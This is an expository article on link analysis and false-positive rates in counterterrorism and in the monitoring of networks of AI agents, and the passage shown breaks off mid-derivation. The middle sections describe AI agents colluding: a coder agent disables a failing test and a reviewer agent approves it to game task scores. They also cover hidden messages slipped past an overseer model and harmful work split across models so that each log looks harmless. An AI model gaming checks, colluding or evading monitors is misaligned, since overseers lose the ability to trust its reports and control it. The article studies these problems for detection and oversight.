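# Detecting covert networks by link analysis: false positives in counterterrorism and in the monitoring of AI agents

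## What link analysis looks for and how its errors are counted

Link analysis is the study of records as a graph, in which nodes stand for people or things and links stand for relations or contacts between them. Police forces and intelligence agencies use it to search for covert networks, which are groups whose members cooperate while hiding their membership or purpose. Most of the records are routine, such as phone bills, bank transfers, travel bookings and addresses, and nearly everyone in them is innocent. More recently, computer scientists have proposed the same kind of search for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, because agents that work together also leave records of who contacted whom. How often does such a search flag the innocent, and do the errors familiar from counterterrorism also occur when the nodes are AI agents?

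### Five people and their calls

Suppose investigators have a month of phone records for five people. They know that Adam belongs to a terrorist cell, but not yet that Bella and Dina do too. Carl runs a pizzeria, and Emil is a customer. Adam rings Bella, Bella rings Dina, and Adam, Dina and Emil all ring Carl, who rings nobody.

Adam is the seed, a node that investigators already know or strongly suspect belongs to the group. In contact chaining, an analyst collects the seed's contacts, then the contacts of those contacts, one step (or hop) at a time. The first hop from Adam reaches Bella and Carl, and the second reaches Dina and Emil, the only people left in the network. The analyst has found both hidden members, but has also collected two people who are connected to the group only through a pizzeria.

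A second hop can suggest who connects two known members of a network. Members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, gave this reason for using it in a statement on phone records that the government collected under the USA Freedom Act. Suppose investigators know that Adam and Dina are members, but not who passes Dina her instructions. Bella is just an unknown number after one hop from Adam, but a second hop places her between two known members, which makes her look like a go-between. But as PCLOB also noted, the second hop takes in calls in which neither party was the original suspect. These include Bella's call to Dina and Emil's call to order dinner.

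Chaining treats everyone within reach alike. Guilt by association, in the technical sense, ranks them by scoring a node as suspicious when its neighbours are suspicious. A simple version gives Adam a fixed score of 1 and everyone else 0, then replaces each other person's score with the average of their contacts' scores. After two rounds Bella has 0.50, Dina 0.42, and Carl and Emil 0.33 each. This order is right, but the gaps are small and it is partly luck. If Emil had not bought from Carl, Carl's only customers would have been Adam and Dina, and he would have tied with Bella at 0.50. If the analyst keeps averaging, all four scores rise towards 1, so somebody has to decide when to stop. The method depends on homophily, the tendency of nodes to link to others of the same class, but terrorists also have contact with people who are not terrorists, such as when they order pizza.

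Graph pattern matching does not have to start from a known person such as Adam. The analyst describes a threat as a small graph and searches the large one for parts that match it, exactly or approximately. One such pattern is a go-between, a person who has calls with two people who have no calls with each other. This graph contains six matches. Adam–Bella–Dina is the one the analyst wants, and the other five are accidental, including one in which Adam is the go-between for Bella and Carl. A stricter pattern, in which the first person calls the second and the second calls the third within ten minutes, removes nearly all the accidental matches. It still matches Bella, Dina and Carl whenever Dina calls Carl to order a pizza straight after Bella's call. Innocent activity that resembles the activity sought is called clutter.

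### Searching with a seed and without one

These methods serve two tasks that people often confuse. In a seeded search, investigators know at least one member of a group and want to find the rest. In an unseeded search, they don't know of any members and may not even know that a group exists.

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, similarly distinguished subject-based analysis, which traces links from known individuals or things, from pattern-based analysis, which looks for statistical regularities in large data sets. They favoured subject-based analysis, and their main example was the attacks of 11 September 2001. US agencies had connected two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, to al-Qaeda before the attacks. Nawaf al-Hazmi and Salem al-Hazmi bought their plane tickets with the same Visa card and the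 same New Jersey address. Ahmed al-Nami applied for a Florida identity card with an address that Nawaf al-Hazmi had also used. Hani Hanjour and Majed Moqed took a hotel room in Maryland, where al-Mihdhar and both al-Hazmis joined them. Salem al-Hazmi, al-Nami, Hanjour and Moqed were therefore each directly linked to at least one of the two men the agencies already knew about, and there were more links beyond these.

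The list is striking, but it was drawn up after the attacks. Jonas and Harper conceded that it takes hindsight to suppose that an investigation would have caught all 19 hijackers. A more important gap for false positives is that the list covers only links among the guilty, so it doesn't show how many innocent landlords, flatmates and fellow guests had the same kind of link to al-Mihdhar or al-Hazmi.

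Congress put much the same distinction into law. The Data Mining Reporting Act requires federal agencies to report pattern-based searches for terrorists or criminals, but exempts searches that start from a named individual. The *2009 Data Mining Report* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, said that ODNI ran no pattern-based searches of that kind, but that its analysts often used link analysis tools that begin with a known or suspected terrorist. The Act doesn't cover those tools, so the annual reports to Congress don't show how well seeded searches perform.

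Taipale (2007), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, called the split between subject-based and pattern-based analysis a "generally false dichotomy". This seems right as a point about methods, since an analyst can limit a search for the go-between pattern to people within two hops of Adam, which uses both a subject and a pattern. But investigators still differ in what they know at the start, and this affects the errors because it changes the population they search. Ted Senator (2009), in *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications*, argued that people already in a lawfully collected intelligence database, or connected to someone in it, are more likely than average to be dangerous, whereas there is no prior reason to think that of people who board aeroplanes. He concluded that techniques which start from known risky individuals are often the most effective. However,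 these techniques miss groups without a known member, and if investigators start from an innocent person by mistake, they direct the whole search at that person's friends.

### Counting the errors

Five people are too few for rates. Suppose instead that a detector examines 100,000 people, of whom 100 belong to the group, with these results:

| | Members | Innocent people | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
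| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Four of the usual measures come straight from the table.

- The base rate is the share of all cases examined that really are what the search is for: 100 of 100,000, or 0.1 per cent.
- Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of real cases that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80 per cent.
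- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags: 999 of 99,900, or 1 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real: 80 of 1,079, or about 7.4 per cent.

People often confuse the last two. Here, "one per cent false positives" means that one innocent person in a hundred sets off an alarm, not that one alarm in a hundred is wrong. Because there are so many innocent people, about 93 per cent of the alarms are wrong.

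Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, does not show this problem. The detector in the table is right about 98,981 people, so its accuracy is 99.0 per cent. A detector that never flags anybody would score 99.9 per cent and find no one. When targets are rare, accuracy mostly measures how often the detector is right about innocent people, and even a very high rate leaves a large number of mistakes. Senator worked through a more extreme case, in which a classifier that is 99.9 per cent accurate is applied to 300 million people, of whom 3,000 are real targets, and produces about 100 false alarms for every true one. (Bayes' rule gives the general relation.) He used the case to answer the objection, arguing that no serious system would act on one classifier. It would pass the riskiest cases through further stages, each with more data, and a human analyst would review them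 before anything happened to anyone. These stages can help considerably if their errors are independent.

The remaining measure, AUC, is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Most detectors produce a score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which a score becomes an alarm. Each threshold gives its own version of the table, with its own recall and false-positive rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold. AUC equals the chance that a random real case scores higher than a random innocent one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The detector in the table has only two scores, flagged and not flagged, and its AUC is 0.895.

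AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors but can mislead as a forecast of how one will perform in use. If 899,100 more innocent people of the same sort were added, the AUC would still be 0.895, but false alarms would rise from 999 to 9,990 and precision would fall from 7.4 per cent to 0.8 per cent. A developer who publishes only an AUC leaves out precision, which is what an investigator most needs to know.

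### AI agents as nodes

In an interaction graph, the nodes are AI agents, tools or accounts, and the links are messages, delegated tasks or shared resources. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built around such a graph. Each agent node contains the agent's standing instructions, declared abilities and role. A tool node is a function that agents can call, such as a file reader. Every link has a timestamp and, unlike an entry on a phone bill, content: the text of the message, the arguments passed to the tool, the response. Before a run, the monitor builds a static graph of all the paths that the system's design allows. During the run, it records what the agents do and can flag an agent as anomalous for, say, calling a tool outside its permissions.

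In a small team of AI agents that writes software, an orchestrator might hand out tasks, a coder write the changes, and a reviewer approve or reject them, with all of them reading and writing a shared task list. The log might record that the coder sent the reviewer a forty-line change at 14:02 and that the reviewer approved it half a minute later. The coder may have switched off a failing test so that the task looks finished, and the reviewer may have noticed but approved the change anyway because the operator scores both agents on finished tasks. This would be collusion, meaning coordination among agents towards a goal that their operators did not set and would not accept. The graph would look the same without the collusion, because a designer created the link from coder to reviewer and the two use it constantly. Any evidence of the collusion would be in the content of the messages, their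 timing, or the quality of the code.

He and colleagues also observe that when coordination fails, no individual agent may appear malicious. Shared memory further complicates detection, since one agent can influence another by editing the task list without sending it a message. Their design assumes that nobody has tampered with the monitor. They tested the monitor on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent system from Microsoft, and reported that it caught hidden anomalies in both. Two case studies can show that a monitor catches some anomalies, but they are far too few to estimate its false-positive rate.

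### Why anyone would watch

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) names miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three basic ways groups of AI agents can fail. The most pressing reason it gives for concern about collusion is that many safety schemes use one AI system to check another, which works only as long as the two don't cooperate against the people relying on the scheme.

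Some of the evidence they cite concerns hidden messages. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 got a concealed message past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for GPT-3.5. The experimenters had told the model to do this, so the result measures ability, not inclination. GPT-4 is also now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models. In another case, where no agents colluded, Jones and colleagues showed that a person could split a harmful programming task between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few, and each model's own log could look harmless. Single models produced the vulnerable code less than 3 per cent of the time, and the combination did so 43 per cent of the time.

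Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and margins then rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. These systems were much simpler than language-model agents, but the case matters for link analysis because the collusion need not have involved any messages. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) uses the economists' distinction between explicit collusion, which relies on meetings, agreements or other communication, and tacit collusion, in which each party only has to watch the others' moves and match them. Hammond and colleagues add that this distinction may not hold for AI agents, whose choices can also line up because of a common cause. Two copies of one model, for example, might act alike without exchanging messages, and a graph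 of messages would then show no link between them.

Hammond and colleagues recommend monitoring networks of agents as well as individual agents, including the clusters that form and the nodes that become central. They suggest tamper-evident logs and permanent agent identifiers to support this, and they also warn about the privacy of the people the agents serve. When they wrote, groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026) says that agents are increasingly deployed and that systems built and run by different organisations will interact. No single operator would then hold all the logs.

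Evidence on false positives in both fields comes from several kinds of source, and how much each can show depends on which cells of the table it fills. Theory fills them all, but with assumed numbers. Tests on simulated data give exact counts because the designers know who the members are, but the innocent people in them behave only as the designers imagined. Reconstructions of known terrorist networks fill the member column and very little of the innocent column. Auditors of real programmes can check what became of the people flagged, but they cannot count the members a programme missed. Computer security and social platforms supply many more cases, though the attackers there are often machines or fake accounts. In experiments with AI agents, the researchers plant the collusion and so choose the base rate. Observing deployed agents mainly helps fill the innocent column, since it records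 how much agents coordinate in their ordinary work.

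## Why rare groups yield mostly false alarms, and how far links help

Three numbers determine what share of a detector's alarms are real: the base rate b, the recall t and the false-positive rate f. For a person picked at random, the chance of being a member who sets off an alarm is b × t, and the chance of being an innocent person who sets one off is (1 − b) × f. Every alarm comes from one of these two kinds of people, so

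precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

If the 3,000 targets in Senator's population of 300 million are members of covert groups, the base rate of membership is 1 in 100,000. This time the detector flags 90 per cent of members (t = 0.9) and one innocent person in a thousand (f = 0.001). It finds 2,700 members and flags about 300,000 innocent people, so its precision is 0.9 per cent, with 111 false alarms for every true one.

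Before the search, the odds that a given person is a member are 1 to 99,999. An alarm multiplies these odds by the recall divided by the false-positive rate, t/f, which is 900 here. That is strong evidence, but it raises the odds to only about 1 to 111. For half of all alarms to be correct, f would have to equal bt/(1 − b), where b is the share of people who are members. For a rare group this is almost exactly bt, here 0.000009, so the detector could flag only one innocent person in about 111,000. Catching every member would raise precision only from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent, whereas halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it.

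The same detector would do very well on a more common problem, such as credit card fraud. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Data Mining for Terrorists*, pointed out that thieves misuse about 1 per cent of US credit cards each year. At that base rate, the detector (t = 0.9, f = 0.001) has a precision of 90 per cent. Card companies also need only phone the cardholder to check a false alarm. Jonas and Harper gave a medical example in which false alarms do more harm. If one American in a thousand has a disease, and doctors give everyone a test that catches 99 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people, they will find 297,000 patients and send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy.

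How precise a search must be to be acceptable depends on how intrusive it is. Taipale cites a 1971 case, *United States v. Lopez*, in which a federal court accepted the profiling of air passengers as possible hijackers, although only 6 per cent of those selected for intrusive searches were armed. Months of surveillance would be much harder to defend at that precision than an airport search that takes a few minutes.

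### The objection to Total Information Awareness

This arithmetic entered public debate in January 2003, over Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme on finding terrorists in very large collections of everyday records. USACM, the US policy committee of a professional society for computer scientists, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), objected in a letter to the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Letter from ACM Senate Committee on Armed Services Leaders* (2003) gives the example of a system that is 99.9 per cent accurate, which USACM thought unachievable in practice. If the government processed everyone's records monthly, even that system could wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year.

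Later that year, Jensen, Rattigan and Blau pointed out in *Information Awareness* that the yearly figure of 3 million assumes the system wrongly flags mostly different people each month. One person in a thousand is about 290,000 Americans a month. The errors are unlikely to change that much, because someone who sends money to a relative in Yemen on the first of every month will produce much the same data in March as in February. If the system wrongly flagged the same people every month, the yearly total would still be about 290,000, so Jensen and colleagues judged that the assumption could inflate the figure as much as tenfold.

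Even with the correction, the system flags 290,000 innocent people, still far more than any plausible number of terrorists. The correction also means that checking these people again won't clear them, because the system repeats its errors.

Schneier's figures for terrorism have a similar problem. He assumed a trillion events a year, such as calls, emails and purchases, with ten real plots among them and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. That gives a billion false alarms for each real plot, or 27 million alarms a day in total. But for credit cards he had counted cards rather than purchases, and one of his readers soon complained that the comparison was rigged. The police would not open a new investigation every time the same person made a phone call. If we count people instead, a 1 per cent rate gives 3 million false alarms in a population of 300 million, which is far fewer but still unworkable.

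### Using the neighbours' scores

Jensen and colleagues also replied to the main objection. They argued that the critics had imagined an unrealistically crude detector, which treats each person as unrelated to everyone else, gives only a yes-or-no result, and assesses each person once, and they changed all three of these features.

The detector uses relational data, meaning records that connect people to each other, much as doctors who suspect an inherited disease ask about the patient's relatives. It ranks people by a score instead of answering yes or no, which keeps mild suspicions available for later use. It then makes a second pass through the data, in which each person's new score is the average of their own first score and the first scores of everyone they are linked to.

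The second pass works because chance errors rarely affect a whole group at once. An innocent person who gets a high score by chance probably has innocent contacts with ordinary scores, which bring the average down. If a terrorist happens to look ordinary, the other members of the cell probably don't, so the average goes up. This method doesn't require knowing a member in advance, unlike the version of guilt by association that starts from Adam.

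To test this, Jensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 clusters of five people each. They chose five because all but one of the 11 September hijacking cells had five members; the other had four. Each cluster had a 2 per cent chance of being a terrorist cell, so about 100 of the 5,000 people were terrorists. Innocent people's first-pass scores came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Terrorists' scores came from the same distribution shifted up by 1.5, so the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. Each person made four links, and each link had a 50 per cent chance of going to someone in the same cluster. They used this probability as their measure of homophily.

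The second pass found more of the terrorists than the first at any given false-positive rate. Performance improved with higher homophily and with a larger separation between the two sets of scores. When homophily was high, the number of links each person had made little difference.

However, Jensen and colleagues reported their results as ROC curves and AUC, which do not depend on the base rate. The base rate in their simulation was 2 per cent, while they noted that even extremely high estimates put potential terrorists at fewer than one in 10,000 of the US population. Their results therefore show that links help, but not whether most alarms in a real search would be right.

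### A simplified calculation at one in 10,000

The following estimate of the precision uses the paper's settings but is not from the paper. Suppose each person has eight contacts, four from links they made and four from links others made to them, and half of these contacts belong to the person's own group. The second pass then averages nine scores, the person's own and those of the eight contacts, and five of the nine come from the person's group.

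For a terrorist, five of the nine scores have a mean of 1.5 and the other four have a mean of 0, so the average has a mean of 5 × 1.5 / 9, or 0.83. For an innocent person with only innocent contacts, the mean is 0. Averaging nine independent scores cuts the standard deviation to a third, so the separation is 0.83 / 0.33, or 2.5 standard deviations, up from 1.5. The results below assume that the operator sets the threshold to catch half of the terrorists.

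| | AUC | False-positive rate at 50% recall | Precision at a base rate of 2% | Precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First pass | 0.86 | 6.7% | 13% | 0.07% |
| Second pass | 0.96 | 0.6% | 62% | 0.8% |

At the simulation's base rate, most alarms are false after the first pass but true after the second. At 1 in 10,000, the AUC is still 0.96 and the relative improvement is just as large, about tenfold, but more than 99 per cent of the alarms remain false. A country of 300 million would have 30,000 terrorists at that rate. Either pass would find 15,000 of them, and the second would reduce the number of innocent people flagged from 20 million to 1.9 million.

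The calculation favours link analysis in one respect, because it assumes that every member of a cell has a link to every other. If links fall at random, some pairs will have two links and others none. A member will then have direct links to about three of the other four members, the separation will be closer to 2 than to 2.5, and precision will be between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent.

But averaging helps far more when the first pass is stronger. If the first separation is 2.33 instead of 1.5, the false-positive rate is 1 per cent at 50 per cent recall. With every member linked to every other, the second separation is 3.9, and precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 rises from 0.5 per cent to about 50 per cent. Such a search could therefore work even at such a low base rate, if the first scores were already good and the links behaved as the model assumes.

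### What the links have to be like

Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that their model was naive and that many of its assumptions were almost certainly unjustified in practice. They set out four conditions for a real system to get the same benefit.

Links help only if the records show moderate or high homophily. In the simplified calculation, averaging nine scores helps only if more than three of them come from the person's own group. With exactly three, the separation stays at 1.5, and with fewer, the second pass is worse than the first. Phone records in which a terrorist's calls go mostly to family, shops and colleagues would fail this test, even if they included every call within the cell.

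For links to help, the terrorists must also be linked to each other. Jensen and colleagues expected almost no advantage in a search for people who act alone. In the simplified calculation, using links makes such a search worse, because averaging one high score with eight ordinary ones leaves a separation of only 0.5. To catch half of the lone attackers, the second pass would have to flag 31 per cent of innocent people, compared with 6.7 per cent for the first.

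The first pass's errors must be independent of the links, which may be the hardest condition to meet. People in the same family or workplace share many traits besides guilt or innocence. If the first pass gives high scores to people who often travel to Pakistan, every member of a family with grandparents in Lahore may get a high score, and the second pass will then count each relative's score as confirmation of the others'. Jensen and colleagues thought the assumption of independence was almost certainly false in many specific cases, and it could also be false for AI agents that are copies of one model.

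Even a few such families can make most alarms false. Suppose that for every real cell there are ten innocent families of the same size whose members all score like terrorists. If terrorists are 1 in 10,000 people, these families would include only 1 in 1,000. But the detector can't tell them from real cells however many scores it averages, so no more than one alarm in 11 can be right. Adding links would only make the detector assign these innocent families a higher probability of being cells.

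Lastly, the records must be hard to avoid, even for someone who knows about the search. Terrorists could stop phoning each other, use false identities, or make many irrelevant calls to hide the ones that matter. USACM predicted that terrorists would take great care to look statistically normal. Taipale answered that evasion leaves its own traces. When the British manned a roadblock during the conflict with the IRA, they often watched the side roads for drivers who turned off to avoid it. This is a fair point, but turning off is good evidence only if few innocent drivers do it, so the false-positive rate matters here too.

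The independence condition also matters for screening in several stages, which Senator proposed as the remedy for false alarms. In his example, 5 per cent of the 300 million people form a high-risk group whose members are ten times as likely as others to be among the 3,000 targets. This group would contain 15 million people, including roughly 1,000 targets. Two classifiers, 99 and 99.9 per cent accurate, screen the group in turn. If their errors are independent, the first wrongly flags 150,000 people and the second clears all but 150 of them, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining suspects are real. If both classifiers tend to wrongly flag the same sort of people, as many as 15,000 innocent people remain and precision is about 6 per cent, even though the classifiers are just as accurate.

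Senator relied on link analysis to recover the targets outside the high-risk group. Taipale described the same design to the Senate and said that early research had shown it was feasible, but that it needed more research in real systems.

Stages can also limit how much data the government collects. Jensen and colleagues simulated a version in which the system collects links only for the 2 per cent of people with the highest first scores, then for their contacts. Accuracy was lower, but the system needed the complete records of only about 10 per cent of the population. In a country of 300 million, that would still be 30 million people.

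### How a false label spreads

Jensen and colleagues' model does the averaging once, but many methods repeat it, using conclusions about one person to draw conclusions about the next. A single mistake can then produce many more.

Suppose the analyst in the pizzeria example knows that Adam and Dina are terrorists, and labels as a terrorist anyone who is linked to at least two people with the label. Bella gets the label, correctly, because Adam rings her and she rings Dina. Carl gets it too, because Adam and Dina both order pizza from him. So does a dentist who treats them both. In the next round, Emil gets the label if he uses the same dentist, and so does everybody else in the neighbourhood who uses that dentist and orders pizza from Carl, even if they have no contact with Adam, Bella or Dina.

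Galstyan and Cohen (2005), in *Inferring Useful Heuristics from the Dynamics of Iterative Relational Classifiers*, compared this to an epidemic and looked for a way to stop it in time. Their method starts from some known members and, in each round, labels anyone whose links to labeled people add up to at least a threshold. It never removes a label. If the threshold is too low, the label soon reaches everybody, and if it is too high, hardly anybody new gets it. At thresholds in between, they often saw the label spread in two waves, first through the hidden members and later through everyone else.

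True labels tend to spread faster because covert agents have more links to each other than benign agents have to them. In one of Galstyan and Cohen's random networks, with 100 covert agents and 1,000 benign ones, a covert agent had links to about 20 other covert agents on average, while a benign agent had links to about four. A benign agent is therefore unlikely to reach the threshold until the label has spread widely. Their rule is to choose the threshold that separates the two waves most clearly and to stop just before the second wave begins. The analyst can see the waves by counting new labels in each round, without knowing which are correct.

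One test of this method used the Hats Simulator, a virtual world for testing intelligence tools, in which agents travel to meetings. The simulation had 50 known adversaries, 150 covert ones and 1,000 benign agents, and the strength of a link was the number of meetings two agents had both attended. With a threshold of 6, the stopping rule ended the process after the fifth round. By then the method had found 118 of the 150 covert adversaries and mislabelled 8 of the 1,000 benign agents, for a precision of 94 per cent. When allowed to continue, it soon labelled every agent an adversary.

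This is an impressive result for such a simple method, but the simulated world made the task easier in two ways. Only adversaries attended the meetings that adversary organisations planned, with no bystanders such as waiters or landlords present. The base rate was also very high, as 13 per cent of the agents without a label at the start were covert adversaries. With the same recall and false-positive rate at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision would be about 1 per cent. Precision may be higher than that in a search that starts from known members. Most people in a large country have no contact with the group, so the label would be less likely to spread to them and the false-positive rate across the whole population would probably be lower. Most of the people wrongly flagged would be close to the known members.

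Galstyan and Cohen also tested the method on real data, a set of computer science papers linked by shared authors and citations. For the 344 papers on reinforcement learning, the two waves appeared reliably, and the method reached an F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 0.66 starting from seven known papers. More starting papers did not necessarily help, since each one is another place from which the label can leak out. For neural networks, a much larger topic with 1,269 papers, there was no clear sign of two waves, and an analyst who doesn't see them has no warning of when to stop. They suggested that the method works best for a class that is a small part of the whole, which is encouraging for finding rare groups.

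Galstyan and Cohen, in *Empirical Comparison of “Hard” and “Soft” Label Propagation for Relational Classification*, found that spreading scores, as in the averaging of Adam's contacts, is often no safer than spreading labels that can't be changed once assigned. They simulated networks of 200 targets and 2,000 others, with 40 of the targets known at the start. In one set of networks, spreading scores had an AUC of 0.95 and spreading labels 0.97, but at a false-positive rate of about 5 per cent, the recall of the label method was up to 30 percentage points higher. For some settings, the label method also performed much better when some of the starting labels were wrong, although scores did better when the two classes overlapped heavily. In a search for rare targets, only the part of the ROC curve with very few false positives matters, and two detectors with nearly the same AUC can differ greatly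 there.

### Too few attacks to learn from

Galstyan and Cohen's methods need known members to start from. So did the methods that US intelligence agencies mostly used, according to a document quoted in Government Executive's *Agency explores new tool to connect intelligence dots* (2006). The document was about Tangram, a planned system for scoring suspects. Jensen and colleagues' model doesn't need a known member, but it needs a first score for everybody, which came from a random number generator in their simulation. A real system would normally learn to score people from past cases.

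Jonas and Harper argued that there are far too few known examples of terrorism for a model to learn from. Companies that look for credit-card fraud have many thousands of known examples a year. Major terrorist incidents happen only once or twice every few years, and each has its own plan and methods, so a model has no common pattern to learn. If the model instead flags whatever is unusual, the police will get a list of people with unusual lives, and terrorists can stay off it by acting normally. Jonas and Harper thought this approach could be worse than searching at random.

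In the days after 11 September, Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, searched for people in America with characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including their ethnicity and religion. His list had 1,200 names, and five were hijackers who had died in the attacks. Finding five of the 19 hijackers this way, from a population of nearly 300 million, is in one sense remarkable. But more than 99 per cent of the people on the list were not hijackers, even though Asher already knew what the attackers had done and who they were, which someone searching before the attacks would not have known.

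Jonas and Harper also noted that when shops use data mining to choose whom to write to, over 90 per cent of the people they pick don't respond. Taipale objected that this is the wrong measure. If 5 per cent of the chosen households respond, compared with 2.5 per cent if the shop had written to everyone, the shop has halved its costs. He argued that any such improvement, which data miners call lift, would help agencies decide where to put their limited staff. Lift of this size does help in deciding where to send patrols, but it is of almost no use in deciding whom to investigate, because doubling a chance of 1 in 10,000 only raises it to 1 in 5,000.

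Taipale proposed making up for the lack of past attacks by learning from what comes before an attack. Identity theft, front businesses, illegal money transfers and weapons purchases are all much more common than terrorism, so there are enough cases to train a model for each. Someone flagged by several of these models would be more suspicious than someone flagged by one. He also proposed red teams, who would work out how to carry out an attack by drawing on past plots and manuals from jihadist websites.

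Combining models could help a great deal if they were independent. Three independent signals that are each 20 times as common among terrorists as among other people would together multiply the odds by 8,000. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that gives a precision of 44 per cent. However, ordinary criminal gangs also steal identities, run front businesses, move money and buy weapons, and they often do all four. The models would flag these gangs too, so the true precision would be much lower than 44 per cent. Red teams can suggest what to look for, but testing a detector on imaginary plots doesn't measure its recall on real ones.

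Senator made a similar argument to Taipale's but conceded more. He agreed that there are far too few attacks for statistically valid learning, and that predictive data mining is unlikely to be useful as the first step of mass screening. He thought it might become useful later in the process, combined with link analysis, if researchers found ways to learn from very few examples.

Analysts can also develop patterns without relying on past cases. Senator described a system for detecting improper trading whose designers based its patterns on market regulations and on hypotheses about how traders might break them. They tested and revised the patterns repeatedly before using them. An analyst could write patterns for a terrorist plot the same way, but would have very few real plots to test them on.

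## How graph pattern matching works and how often patterns occur by chance

Analysts who write their own patterns need software to search for them. SRI International, a research institute in California, built one such tool, the Link Analysis Workbench (LAW), for the US defence research agency DARPA. *Link Analysis Workbench* (Berry, Harrison and colleagues, 2004) explains how it works. Users also need to know how many of the matches are accidental.

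### From a drawing to a ranked list

An analyst using LAW draws the threat as a small graph, called a pattern. Every node has a type, such as person, phone call or purchase, and every link has a label. The types come from an ontology, a hierarchy of concepts in which, for example, phone calls and emails are both kinds of communication. A pattern can contain smaller patterns, allow alternatives, or specify numbers, such as "three or more meetings".

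Suppose the analyst wants to find anyone who took a phone call from a known terrorist, bought a large amount of fertiliser and rented a van. The records may not show all of this even if it happened, so the analyst also decides how far a match may depart from the pattern and sets a penalty for each departure. LAW can delete a node from the pattern, delete a link, or accept a node of a related type. The edit distance is the smallest total penalty for changes that make the pattern fit the data. The analyst gives any essential part of the pattern an infinite deletion penalty.

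Suppose a missing van rental adds 2 to a match's edit distance, a missing fertiliser purchase adds 4, and an email in place of the phone call adds 1. Adam, the known terrorist in the pizzeria example, phoned Bella, who bought fertiliser but paid cash for the van and left no record of it, so her distance is 2. Adam also phoned Carl, who rented a van to move an oven but bought no fertiliser, so his distance is 4. Adam emailed his uncle, a farmer, who bought fertiliser and rented a van to carry it. The uncle's distance is only 1, so he ranks first, ahead of Bella, who is a real member of the cell.

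The edit distance measures how closely a match resembles the analyst's pattern, not how likely the suspects are to be guilty. Extra data don't increase the distance in LAW, because the pattern only has to fit a small part of the data, so the uncle's 30 years of farming don't count in his favour. The analyst sets a maximum distance and a maximum number of matches. If the maximum distance is large, an analyst who asks for the ten best matches will get ten whether or not there is a plot.

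Berry and colleagues expected analysts to revise their patterns repeatedly. Wolverton, Harrison and colleagues (2006), in *Software Supported Pattern Development in Intelligence Analysis*, wrote that analysts' needs are "almost impossible to get right the first time". The analyst draws a pattern, looks at the matches, and revises the pattern until it returns the right data. This is sensible when the analyst can recognise the right data. With a terrorist plot, the analyst can check that a pattern still retrieves a known case, but often can't tell whether the other matches are innocent. The analyst may therefore end up with a pattern that mostly returns people who already looked suspicious.

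### Why the search is slow and has to be inexact

There are about 10^30 ways to assign a million people to a five-place pattern, and each extra place multiplies this by a million. LAW avoids checking most of them by starting from the part of the pattern with the fewest candidates, here the known terrorist, and extending the match one link at a time. It drops any partial match that can no longer beat the matches it has already found.

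These shortcuts do not always work well. Exact matching is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast for every pattern and graph could also be used to solve many other hard problems quickly. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. In late November, The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved, and *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported only rumours of a breakthrough. A fast method would save a lot of computing but return the same accidental matches.

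Berry and colleagues timed LAW as it searched simulated data for a pattern in which two groups share a member and each carry out threatening activities. The search took just over a second with about 12,000 links and just under three minutes with about 240,000. Assuming that search time grows in proportion to the data, they estimated an hour and 40 minutes for 7 million links, a size they based on data from the Total Information Awareness experiments. That was ten times longer than they thought most analysts would accept. The estimate may also be too low, because in their own test 20 times as much data took more than 100 times as long. If that growth continued, searching 7 million links would take roughly half a day.

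Speed later became less of a problem. *XLab* (Simek, Davis and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that searches for biological weapons threats in a graph of 40 million entities and 140 million relationships drawn from open sources. The time its inexact search takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the graph.

Simek and colleagues argued against relying on exact matches because records are incomplete, analysts only partly understand how terrorists operate, and terrorists may do something new. In one test, the researchers looked for people working in a particular part of the US who had previously worked for a foreign biotechnology company. There were no exact matches, but the inexact search found all nine matches that had the same meaning and a slightly different structure.

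Missing records alone can defeat an exact search. Suppose four terrorists are all in contact with each other, which makes six links, and each link has an independent 70 per cent chance of being recorded. The chance that all six are recorded is only 12 per cent (0.7^6). If the analyst also accepts matches with one link missing, the chance of finding the group rises to 42 per cent, and accepting up to two missing links raises it to 74 per cent. The looser search also lets in innocent groups, and their number depends on how common nearly complete groups are.

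### Counting chance matches

The simplest way to estimate this is to imagine a population with no terrorists in it, where any two people have a link with the same probability p, whatever other links they have. Mathematicians call this an Erdős–Rényi random graph. If there are N people, there are about N^k ways to put them in the k places of a pattern. The probability that all m of the pattern's links are present is p^m. This counts each match s times, where s is the number of ways to rearrange the pattern's nodes without changing the pattern, so

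expected number of matches ≈ N^k p^m / s.

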